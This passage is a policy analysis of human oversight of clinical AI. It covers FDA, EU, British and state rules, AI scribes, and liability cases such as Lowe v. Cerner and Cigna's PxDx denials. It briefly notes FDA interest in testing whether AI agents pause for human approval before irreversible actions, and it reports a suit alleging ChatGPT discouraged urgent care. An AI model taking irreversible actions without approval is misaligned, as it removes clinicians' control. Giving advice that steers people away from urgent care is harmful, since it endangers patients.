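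| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

The two cardiovascular tools could use the same information and explain their results equally well. A doctor who sees a high long-term risk can repeat the blood pressure measurement, ask about smoking and discuss treatment at the next visit. If the other tool predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor may have to act before doing any of this.

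The back pain tools differ in the same way. For chronic pain, the software might recommend conservative care or referral to a spine surgeon, and the doctor can examine the patient again before choosing. After a car crash, the patient may need immediate treatment.

The FDA looks at whether the clinician has time to consider the basis of the recommendation, so the 24-hour figure is not a fixed cut-off. At a town hall in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the agency's digital health centre said that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail. Use in intensive care is not decisive either, and some alerts can qualify.

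The FDA is right to treat time as a condition for review, but it infers the time available from the kind of decision rather than from the clinician's schedule. In its examples of software that qualifies, it assumes that the clinician will have enough time and training. A family doctor might see a long-term risk score during a ten-minute appointment about something else, while a hospital doctor might have several hours to observe a patient with a high 24-hour risk. Automation bias can also occur without urgency. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, AI-trained physicians reasoned less accurately after receiving faulty advice on written cases, where no real patient was in danger.

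### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA published its previous final version of the guidance in September 2022. The four criteria come from the statute and have not changed, but the agency is now more lenient toward some software that gives a single recommendation.

Software that gives a specific answer or directive instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion. But under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This approach, called enforcement discretion, leaves the software a device in law but in practice lets its maker sell it without FDA clearance.

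The policy covers software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It also covers software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Deoras confirmed at the town hall that it also covers a single risk score where one is clinically appropriate.

Showing only a single answer could make some errors harder to catch, because the doctor has to think of any alternatives unaided. The software is also most likely to leave out a reasonable alternative when its assessment of the case is wrong, which is when the doctor most needs to see one.

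There is a reasonable case for the change, because a list padded with implausible options takes longer to read and may not help anyone, and there is little trial evidence that clinicians catch more errors with a list. But the policy depends on the maker, and sometimes the software, correctly determining that no other option is appropriate.

Under the agency's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, which concerns supporting the clinician's judgement. The agency now considers urgency only under the fourth criterion, as a reason the clinician may be unable to review the advice. The correction on 29 January removed a leftover reference to the old approach. The recommendations about information overload and plain-language descriptions of sources are also new.

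### What evidence does the maker need?

The guidance sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't call for evidence that clinicians notice wrong recommendations. Under the guidance, makers should describe the clinical studies that validated the algorithm. These may show how often the software is right, but not how often its users notice its errors.

All the FDA says about users is that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. When the town hall's moderator asked what kind of usability evidence would be suitable, Deoras replied that the FDA has no specific recommendations but may ask for such evidence if it questions whether the software meets the criterion. Developers can ask the FDA for its view before selling a product if they are unsure, but confident developers don't have to.

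For regulated devices with critical tasks, by contrast, the FDA recommends the simulated-use testing described earlier. This testing might not measure how often clinicians catch errors either, because the maker might show them only correct outputs, but at least someone watches clinicians use the product.

The FDA exempts some software partly because clinicians can check it, but generally asks for less evidence about that checking than it does for software it regulates. This is the main weakness of the approach, because if clinicians rarely catch the errors in an exempt product, the agency has done no premarket review that could have caught them.

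The FDA has some good reasons for relying on disclosure. The statute exempts software based on what its maker intends it to do, and a regulator can compare that intention with the product's labelling and screens. A required error-detection rate would be hard to set, because the measured rate depends on which errors researchers plant and how often. It would also be excessive for many exempt functions, such as reminders about flu vaccination. The health secretary can also withdraw the exemption from a software function, by formal order after notice and comment, on finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

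The agency could still ask for a measurement without setting a passing score. For the kidney software, the maker might show clinicians 40 recommendations, along with everything the software discloses about them. Ten would rest on an outdated test result or a misapplied guideline. If clinicians caught only two of the ten, the maker would struggle to argue that the disclosures enable independent review. If they caught nine, the maker would have much better support for the exemption than a list of disclosures provides.

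Measurement would be especially useful for language models. Deoras said at the town hall that software built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis of its recommendations. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested models' quotations from guidelines and found that a model can give a convincing basis that doesn't fully support its advice.

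The second criterion may also be difficult for some language models to meet. The FDA expects the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. In one example, software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis falls under the agency's oversight if nobody can verify that its information comes from such sources. A tool that answers only from named guidelines should meet this criterion more easily than one that answers from its training data.

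### Where do AI scribes fall?

The guidance doesn't mention AI scribes. According to Faruq and Deoras, the Cures Act separately excludes certain software for administrative support, electronic patient records, and storing or displaying data. So a scribe that only turns a conversation into a note probably isn't a device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency has said documentation agents may fall outside device regulation.

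If a scribe falls under another exclusion, the fourth criterion does not apply. Its maker would not have to show that a doctor can review the basis of a sentence in the note, and could delete the recording without affecting the product's status under this section.

Adding features can change whether a scribe counts as a device. If it suggests possible diagnoses from a conversation about a cough, that function is decision support and has to meet all four criteria to stay exempt. If it analyses the sound of the patient's voice for signs of depression, that function is probably a device. At the town hall, Deoras gave that answer about software that uses short voice recordings to make mental health recommendations. The FDA would consider each function separately, even if one product contained them all.

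The FDA's classification is therefore a poor guide to how hard a tool is to check. Software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan is always a device, even though the radiologist can look at the spot. An AI scribe is probably not a device, even though the doctor may have only their memory to check its note against.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA has begun considering how to evaluate devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way, but Innolitics describes a narrow, clinician-supervised product called UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

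The FDA released the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers for the approaches it discusses.

The paper contains 26 questions and a possible way to rate risk on two axes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that one axis covers what the AI does, from giving general information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The other axis covers how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

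Innolitics, a consultancy that sells services to device makers, describes some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk, even though both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rating.

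Supervised action ranks below autonomous action on the first axis, but the actual difference depends on how well the supervisor checks. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 orders and 50 are wrong. A clinician who catches 60% of the errors lets 20 through, while one who approves every order lets all 50 through, the same number as with no supervisor. To justify a lower risk rating, a maker should have to show how many wrong actions clinicians stop.

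According to Innolitics, the agency suggests testing devices for automation bias and testing whether AI agents stop for human approval before taking irreversible actions. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the paper as proposing to evaluate the final product that users see, not the underlying model alone. This would let researchers test the interface and the AI together.

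Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that products for patients may need stronger controls because people without medical expertise may not recognise a mistake. The same reasoning could apply to clinicians who have the expertise but lack the time or evidence to catch a mistake.

One larger question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could include independent clinicians reviewing samples of real outputs. Innolitics supports this trade because it would save makers money and catch failures that no earlier study could predict. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has proposed similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

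If the agency accepted more uncertainty, clinicians would probably have to catch more errors while the evidence was coming in. Sampling could measure how well they do this, but only if the independent reviewers compared each AI output with what the supervising clinician approved. Reviewing the AI's output alone would show how often it was wrong but not how often the clinician caught the error.

### Who should be responsible for the device's performance?

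The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups argued that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Hospitals and medical groups responding to an earlier FDA request about AI devices similarly told the agency that manufacturers were responsible for monitoring them after sale, according to MedTech Dive.

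The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes, with refinements. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and health systems, also wants clinician oversight and practical feasibility to be central to the rules.

These positions are partly compatible, since clinicians could keep reviewing outputs while makers took responsibility for showing that the review works. The positions would conflict if a maker cited clinician oversight as a reason to provide less evidence of its own. The provider groups have a strong argument, because a maker can plant errors in its product and test hundreds of users, while a single doctor sees only the errors they happen to notice.

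Even a strict version of the framework might not apply to much clinical AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices or specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the exercise would inform future guidance, but Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance followed years later. On 3 November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) covered the comments but reported no decision.

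## What do other laws and professional rules demand of the maker, the hospital and the clinician?

In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation partly because a clinician can review the basis of its advice. The EU's AI Act has no such exemption. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines clarify that human involvement doesn't affect whether an AI system counts as high-risk. Human oversight is instead a requirement for high-risk systems. A maker therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a doctor will check every output, and must design the system so that the doctor can check them.

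Professional rules and some US state laws put the duty on the clinician or the insurer, usually without defining a sufficient check.

### What the EU asks of makers

The text of the Act's rule on oversight, as amended to July 2026, appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

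- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Makers can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The maker of the tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans might warn radiologists that the tool often misses small bleeds, mark the region that triggered each flag, and let them remove a wrong flag from the report.

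The article doesn't specify how many errors an effective overseer should catch, or mention the time a check takes. It requires a particular check only for identifications made by remote biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and has no equivalent for a cancer diagnosis. Two competent people must separately verify each identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

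The part about automation bias may be the hardest to enforce. The Act requires makers to enable awareness of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, question how a regulator could enforce this. Awareness may not be enough either, since in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, faulty advice misled even physicians trained in AI. A warning on the login screen might satisfy a lenient regulator without helping clinicians catch more errors.

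Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act, by focusing on makers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a maker can't do much about a radiologist's having 20 scans to read in an hour.

### What the EU asks of hospitals

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital, a deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a deployer's duties. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed could be dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the authorities.

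"Support" might include time to check, but the article doesn't mention time. It also preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the maker's oversight measures, so a hospital could argue that it alone decides how long appointments last. The maker's instructions could weaken this argument. If they state that a radiologist needs two minutes to review each result, a hospital that allows 30 seconds is arguably not following them. A maker that wants clinicians to have time to check could therefore specify a review time in the instructions, although this might make the product harder to sell.

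Neither article places a duty on a doctor whom the hospital employs. But a doctor who runs their own practice can be a deployer, and would then have the same duties as a hospital.

### Which tools, and from when?

Most high-risk clinical AI is classed that way because of medical device law. A system qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess it before sale. This covers most software that reads scans, but not a scribe that isn't a device, even if its notes are hard to check. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

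These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

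Some tools will be exempt for longer. If a maker starts selling a CT tool in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model after the new requirements take effect without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include tools made for some public hospitals.

For devices, the body that assesses the product under device law will also check it against the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14. This avoids two assessments, but the trade association MedTech Europe had asked to go further and let makers meet the high-risk requirements through the existing device regulations, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith notes that only machinery left the high-risk regime. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*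 reports that similar calls continued at a conference in Barcelona.

The industry may still get part of what it wanted. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission could decide that the usability testing in device law makes Article 14 partly redundant. That would be a mistake if makers could pass the usability tests by showing clinicians only correct outputs.

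Makers and hospitals already have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and this duty covers every AI system, including scribes. After the Omnibus, they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

### How will anyone test oversight in the EU?

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains which systems are high-risk and leaves the requirements to later guidelines. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to human oversight.

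A European standard may be more useful to makers. The German standards body published a draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It has clauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias, which Article 14 mentions briefly or not at all. The testing clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed protocol with planted errors and a required detection rate.

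*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways regulators could assess oversight. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether the overseer has been trained and told about over-reliance, and whether the system has a stop button. With an experiment, researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is much cheaper, but a tool could pass it even if its users catch one error in ten. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the maker justifies it after the fact.

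### British rules for AI scribes

AI scribes mostly fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, but health services and professional regulators have written guidance about them. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents relevant to using scribes, 13 of which address scribes or AI-written records directly.

In its April 2025 guidance, NHS England asks hospitals and practices to appoint a clinical safety officer, prepare a safety case, keep a hazard log and monitor the scribe once it is in use. Suppliers must provide their own safety evidence. NHS England also warns about over-reliance and automation bias. In its interim position from July 2025, NHS Scotland asks for a manufacturer's safety assessment and approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator.

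AI scribes may fall under the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, because they summarise conversations as well as transcribe them. NHS England says summarising is likely to make a scribe a medical device, and NHS Scotland says so more firmly. The same product would probably not be a device in the US, so its maker could have to give a regulator evidence in Britain that it would not have to give there.

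A hazard log would be a good place to record whether checking works. Suppose a practice lists "scribe records the wrong dose" as a hazard and "clinician reviews the note" as the control. The practice could add to the log how many wrong doses its clinicians caught in a test, and reconsider the control if they caught only half.

A leaflet from the Royal Devon hospitals promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes", but clinicians can do so every time and still leave errors in the record.

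### How Australian and Canadian bodies word the duty

Australian and Canadian bodies also make verification the main safeguard, but they describe it as three different kinds of duty.

The Australasian Institute of Digital Health treats checking the notes as a duty of authorship. The clinician must confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", and the scribe is not responsible for the notes. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also holds the clinician responsible for the quality and accuracy of the summary.

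Ontario's privacy commissioner says organisations that hold health records should have AI-generated information reviewed for accuracy before it enters the record. The software should flag anything that nobody has reviewed and prevent its disclosure until someone has. This rule demands more of the software's design than the others do, because it doesn't rely only on the clinician remembering to check. But software can usually detect only that someone pressed "approve", so it would still release a note that a doctor signed without reading.

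Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the patient's record. A doctor who doesn't could presumably face discipline.

These bodies also differ on which errors the check should catch. The Australian Commission warns that scribes may fabricate a diagnosis, add or omit steps in treatment, or confuse "medication" with "mediation". Ontario is more concerned that an uncorrected fabrication will spread to other records. Manitoba's regulator warns that clinicians may become complacent. A doctor following all this advice would look for wrong words, missing or invented care, and their own inattention. None of the documents that Atiku compares specifies how long this should take.

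Atiku calls verification an unstable, moving target because the tool, the workload and the clinician's vigilance all change. An NHS centre in south-west England tested scribes and found that every one made errors in its summaries, and that suppliers' accuracy varied over time because they kept updating their algorithms. A doctor might learn in spring that a scribe gets drug names wrong and start checking those carefully. If a summer update fixes that but makes the scribe sometimes omit the word "not", the doctor will be checking for the wrong error.

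The "drafting fiction" of the title is the idea that AI text stays a harmless draft until a clinician approves it. Atiku argues that this moves risk from the system to the clinician unless the organisation provides time for review, a suitable interface and some evidence that the review took place. The guidance should therefore define a reasonable standard of verification and protect time for it.

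The argument is persuasive, but Atiku coded all the documents alone and, on re-reading them, removed 344 of the original 714 codings. The collection also leaves out advice from bodies without regulatory authority, such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, and many doctors may read that advice instead. A study of documents also doesn't show how hospitals apply them. Some hospitals may already protect time for review even without guidance to do so.

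### US state laws

Two US states require human review by statute. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes if, among other requirements, they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in a way that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Practitioners must also tell patients that they are using AI.

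The law requires the practitioner to review the record but does not require the maker to keep a transcript or link the note to it, so a doctor could have no good way to carry out the review. A doctor who reads every record without comparing it with anything has still reviewed it in the ordinary sense of the word. The condition also appears in a provision about diagnostic use, which makes it less clear whether it covers a scribe that only writes notes.

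California Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans and insurers from using AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

This is closer to a duty to verify because it specifies the evidence the reviewer must consider. It applies where a wrong answer would deprive a patient of care, and lets insurers automate approvals. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, a recurring issue in lawsuits over insurers' mass denials.

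### What would show a breach?

Most of these rules don't specify what evidence would prove a breach, so the last column of the table suggests what an investigator could look for. The NHS, Ontario and Manitoba documents differ in legal force, and departing from guidance is not always unlawful.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | Design or conduct | Possible evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14 | Maker | Design | In a realistic test, trained users can't interpret or override wrong outputs |
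| EU Article 26 | Hospital | Conduct | Reviewers have no training, or need permission to reject an output |
| NHS England's scribe guidance | Supplier and hospital | Both | The safety case or hazard log is missing |
| Ontario's privacy guidance | Organisation holding the record | Both | An unreviewed note entered the record or went to another clinic |
| Manitoba's professional rules | Clinician | Conduct | The clinician signed a long note within seconds |
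| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner | Conduct | Logs show that the practitioner never opened the record |
| California SB 1120 | Insurer | Conduct | The physician denied care without opening the patient's history |

If a hospital's log shows one doctor signing 600-word notes in four seconds, the doctor is probably at fault, but if it shows 200 doctors doing so, the more likely causes are the schedule or the design of the tool. Under a rule that applies only to the clinician, this would still count as 200 separate failures.

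Only the Article 14 test in the table would measure whether users can catch errors, and the Act does not expressly require that test. If no one runs it, a maker, hospital or clinician could satisfy these rules without anyone knowing how often users catch errors.

### Should oversight count only if it works?

Ben Green (2022) objects to this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and by shifting the blame to frontline staff when something goes wrong.

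Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight in a compatible way, by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Green wrote about government decisions, but the argument applies easily to medicine. Suppose an AI scribe gets a dose wrong in ten of every 1,000 notes, and its maker counts the clinician's review as the safeguard. Without evidence that the review works, a regulator following Green would assume that all ten errors reach the record. If a test showed that clinicians catch 60% of wrong doses, the regulator would assume that four do.

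The main objection to requiring proof is that it takes time and money, and patients lose out while they wait for a useful tool. Langer and colleagues accept that experiments need specialist staff and often several studies. Results from one setting may not transfer to another, and someone has to decide whether to repeat the tests after each update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues also worry that legal uncertainty could deter small businesses from using AI.

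In the pre-purchase test described earlier, 30 doctors reviewed 100 letters each, which would take about 160 hours in total. A large hospital could spare that time once, but a small practice could not. Repeating the test after every monthly update would take nearly 2,000 hours a year, which even a large hospital would struggle to provide. It would make more sense for the maker to run the full test in several hospitals for each major version, and for each buyer to do a smaller check of its own.

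Delay can also lead to deaths. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported breast screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would therefore find about 70 fewer cancers during a six-month delay in adopting it. However, we know about this benefit only because researchers tested the AI and the radiologists together before recommending it widely.

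MASAI also suggests a limit to Green's demand. The trial measured the results of radiologists and AI working together, not how many AI errors the radiologists caught. If a tool and its users together do better than the care they replace, a regulator has less reason to require separate proof that the checking works. Regulators have the most reason to require it when a maker has no such results and relies on the clinician's review to make up for the tool's known errors, as many makers of AI scribes do.

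Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of assessment, running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. A regulator could also allow limited use while the evidence comes in. A hospital might introduce a scribe in one department, keep the recordings, and have an auditor count the errors left in signed notes before other departments use it. That would delay the wider rollout by a few months, and patients in the first department would depend on an unproven check in the meantime.

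## What have courts and enforcement authorities done when human review was hard or nominal?

Courts seem to have decided very few cases about clinical AI itself, and none of the cases in the table has settled how thoroughly a clinician must check an AI's output. The most useful rulings come from disputes over ordinary hospital software and insurers' refusals to pay for care.

| Case | Subject | Status |
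|---|---|---|
| Wrongful death suit in Alabama | Software that screens for heart abnormalities | Decided, developer not liable |
| Scott Winters's suit against OpenAI | ChatGPT's health advice to a member of the public | Alleged (filed July 2026) |
| Lowe v. Cerner | A hospital's ordering software, without AI | Allowed to proceed to trial (2022) |
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna | Insurance denials | Partly dismissed, partly allowed to proceed (2025) |
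| Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth | Insurance denials | Partly dismissed, partly allowed to proceed |
| Texas Attorney General and Pieces Technologies | Accuracy claims for AI summaries | Settled (2024) |

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer in the Alabama case avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. An agreement can do this without giving doctors any way to check the result.

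The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in the lung. The case involves no clinician, so OpenAI can't argue that a doctor should have caught the error, and the case is unlikely to reveal much about clinicians' review.

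### Two routes to a claim

A patient harmed by a clinical AI's mistake can sue the clinician or hospital for negligence, but has to show that the defendant fell short of reasonable professional care and that this caused the harm. The head of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that providers in most US states remain responsible when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use.

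Both sides of a negligence claim can use the fact that a clinician couldn't check an AI's output. Bettelheim reports an American Medical Association example in which an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results and the physician can't verify what went into it. The physician could argue that a careful colleague would have missed the problem too. The patient could reply that a careful colleague would not have relied on advice they couldn't check, or that the hospital was negligent to require that reliance.

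Detection rates could help to show causation, because a patient usually has to prove that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose a doctor signs an AI scribe's note without reading it, and the note contains a wrong dose. If careful clinicians catch 80% of such errors, the doctor will struggle to argue that reading the note would have made no difference. If they catch only 30%, the doctor can argue that a proper check would probably have missed the error. But the 30% figure would count against the scribe's maker if it had relied on the doctor's review as its safeguard.

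The patient can also sue the maker for defective design or inadequate warnings. Keenan (2022), in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, explains that Virginia law requires a product's design to be reasonably safe for its intended purpose. A patient can show that it isn't by pointing to government standards, industry standards or users' reasonable expectations. A maker must also take reasonable care to warn users of dangers it knows or has reason to know about, unless the danger is obvious.

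Makers often argue in their defense that a trained professional stood between the product and the patient. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, US courts generally accept that makers of drugs and many medical devices can meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor. But a warning such as "review all output" may be inadequate if the maker knows that users can't follow it.

A maker can also blame the professional's mistake for the whole injury. Virginia law makes this difficult, because the maker has to prove that its own negligence did not contribute even slightly. A doctor's mistake also doesn't excuse the maker if the maker's negligence led to the mistake. The maker may therefore have no defence if a badly designed screen leads a doctor to overlook an error.

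### Lowe v. Cerner

The closest precedent on interface design is a case from the Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. It began in April 2016, when a surgeon removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea. She wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously from 4:34 that afternoon, with an alarm if it fell.

She entered the order in Cerner's software, choosing "daily" and "once" from two menus. Choosing "once" triggered a start time of 10:00 the next morning, which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The order-entry screen still displayed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital couldn't change this because Cerner had hardcoded the display.

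The next screen showed the true start time, but the order was the last of 30, and the screen displayed the details of only the first few. The surgeon had to scroll across several screens to read the rest. The software also let her sign all 30 at once, which she did without noticing the start time. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously overnight. At about 10:30 the next morning, the surgeon found him unresponsive, and he was left with brain damage.

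Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. One of her experts, Ross Koppel, applied a usability protocol for electronic health records from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He criticized the first screen because it did not show the surgeon that the software had selected a different start time, and he called the list of orders "convoluted". The other expert, Peter Elkin, applied a standard from a health technology non-profit, under which software should warn users about possible mistakes and help them recover. He considered it a defect that a doctor could approve many orders without reviewing them.

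The trial judge had ruled for Cerner without a trial. The Fourth Circuit overturned the ruling two to one, holding that a jury could reasonably find that both screens were defective and were a cause of Taylor's injuries. The software's federal certification for "safety-enhanced design" did not defeat the claim, because Lowe relied on industry standards and users' expectations.

The majority also let the failure-to-warn claim go ahead. In 2009, a doctor at another hospital had complained that the software delayed a patient's medication until the next day, and Cerner responded by making the actual start time brighter on that hospital's screens. A jury could conclude from this that Cerner knew of the danger. But the layout of the order list could not support that claim by itself.

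Judge Wilkinson dissented, arguing that the surgeon and the hospital's staff were responsible. The software had displayed the correct time before she signed, and the hospital had used it for six years without incident. Nurses had also missed a scheduled check of Taylor's vital signs, and staff had not acted on an anaesthetist's separate order for the same monitoring. Wilkinson warned that lawsuits like this one could discourage products that make patients safer.

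The decision has limited authority. It is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts even within the Fourth Circuit, and it applies Virginia law. The court considered the experts' opinions without deciding whether they would be admissible at trial. It held that a jury should hear the case and did not decide whether Cerner was at fault.

### How far does the case carry over to AI?

An expert could make much the same argument about an AI scribe that lets a doctor sign a long note without scrolling down to a wrong dose. In Lowe, the correct information was available before the surgeon signed, and the majority still thought a jury could find the design defective. A maker therefore can't safely assume that putting a transcript behind a tab will protect the company from liability.

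Other parts of the argument would be weaker for an AI scribe. Cerner's first screen showed the surgeon a false start time for an order she had entered herself, so she had little reason to suspect a problem. A doctor who reads an AI draft knows that software wrote it, and the maker has probably told the doctor to check it. The maker could argue that the risk of error is obvious and needs no further warning. But a doctor may know that scribes make mistakes without knowing that a particular scribe sometimes invents physical examinations in its notes of telephone calls.

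AI errors can also be harder to reproduce. Cerner's software changed the start time whenever a user made the same choices, whereas a language model might omit an allergy once and include it the next time. A patient would probably need complaints from other users or an audit of many notes to show that the maker should have known about the danger.

Lowe's experts could also rely on usability standards written for electronic health records. Standards for checking AI output are less developed, although the German draft described earlier has clauses on reaction time and overload. If a standard eventually required makers to test whether users catch planted errors, a maker that skipped the test would be easier to sue.

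### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

Suits against health insurers address nominal review more directly, though they concern whether an insurer should pay for care, not how a clinician treated a patient. The claims that survived depend largely on statements in the insurers' documents about who would make coverage decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) recounts the plaintiffs' allegations that Cigna's PxDx algorithm identifies claims that don't match preset criteria, and that its doctors then deny these in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

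The 1.2 seconds is an average, so some files may have received more attention. A doctor who spent two minutes on each of ten files in a batch of 1,000, then denied the whole batch with one click, would also average 1.2 seconds per file, but the other 990 files would have had no individual review.

Cigna called the ProPublica report behind the lawsuits "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna also said the suits were based on a fundamental misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In court, it argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide what was medically necessary, because the plaintiffs themselves said doctors used the algorithm.

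The court rejected this argument in March 2025. It held that, even under the standard most favourable to Cigna, the plan's wording clearly ruled out letting an algorithm decide and having a medical director merely push "the button". The plaintiffs could therefore pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefits. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage does not decide whether the allegations are true.

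Cigna won on other points. The court dismissed the claims for the benefits themselves because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. It also held that three plaintiffs could not sue over the algorithm. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that there were no such letters for these patients' claims, and the three offered no contrary evidence.

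The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows how slowly such cases move. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the existing schedule set a trial for November 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

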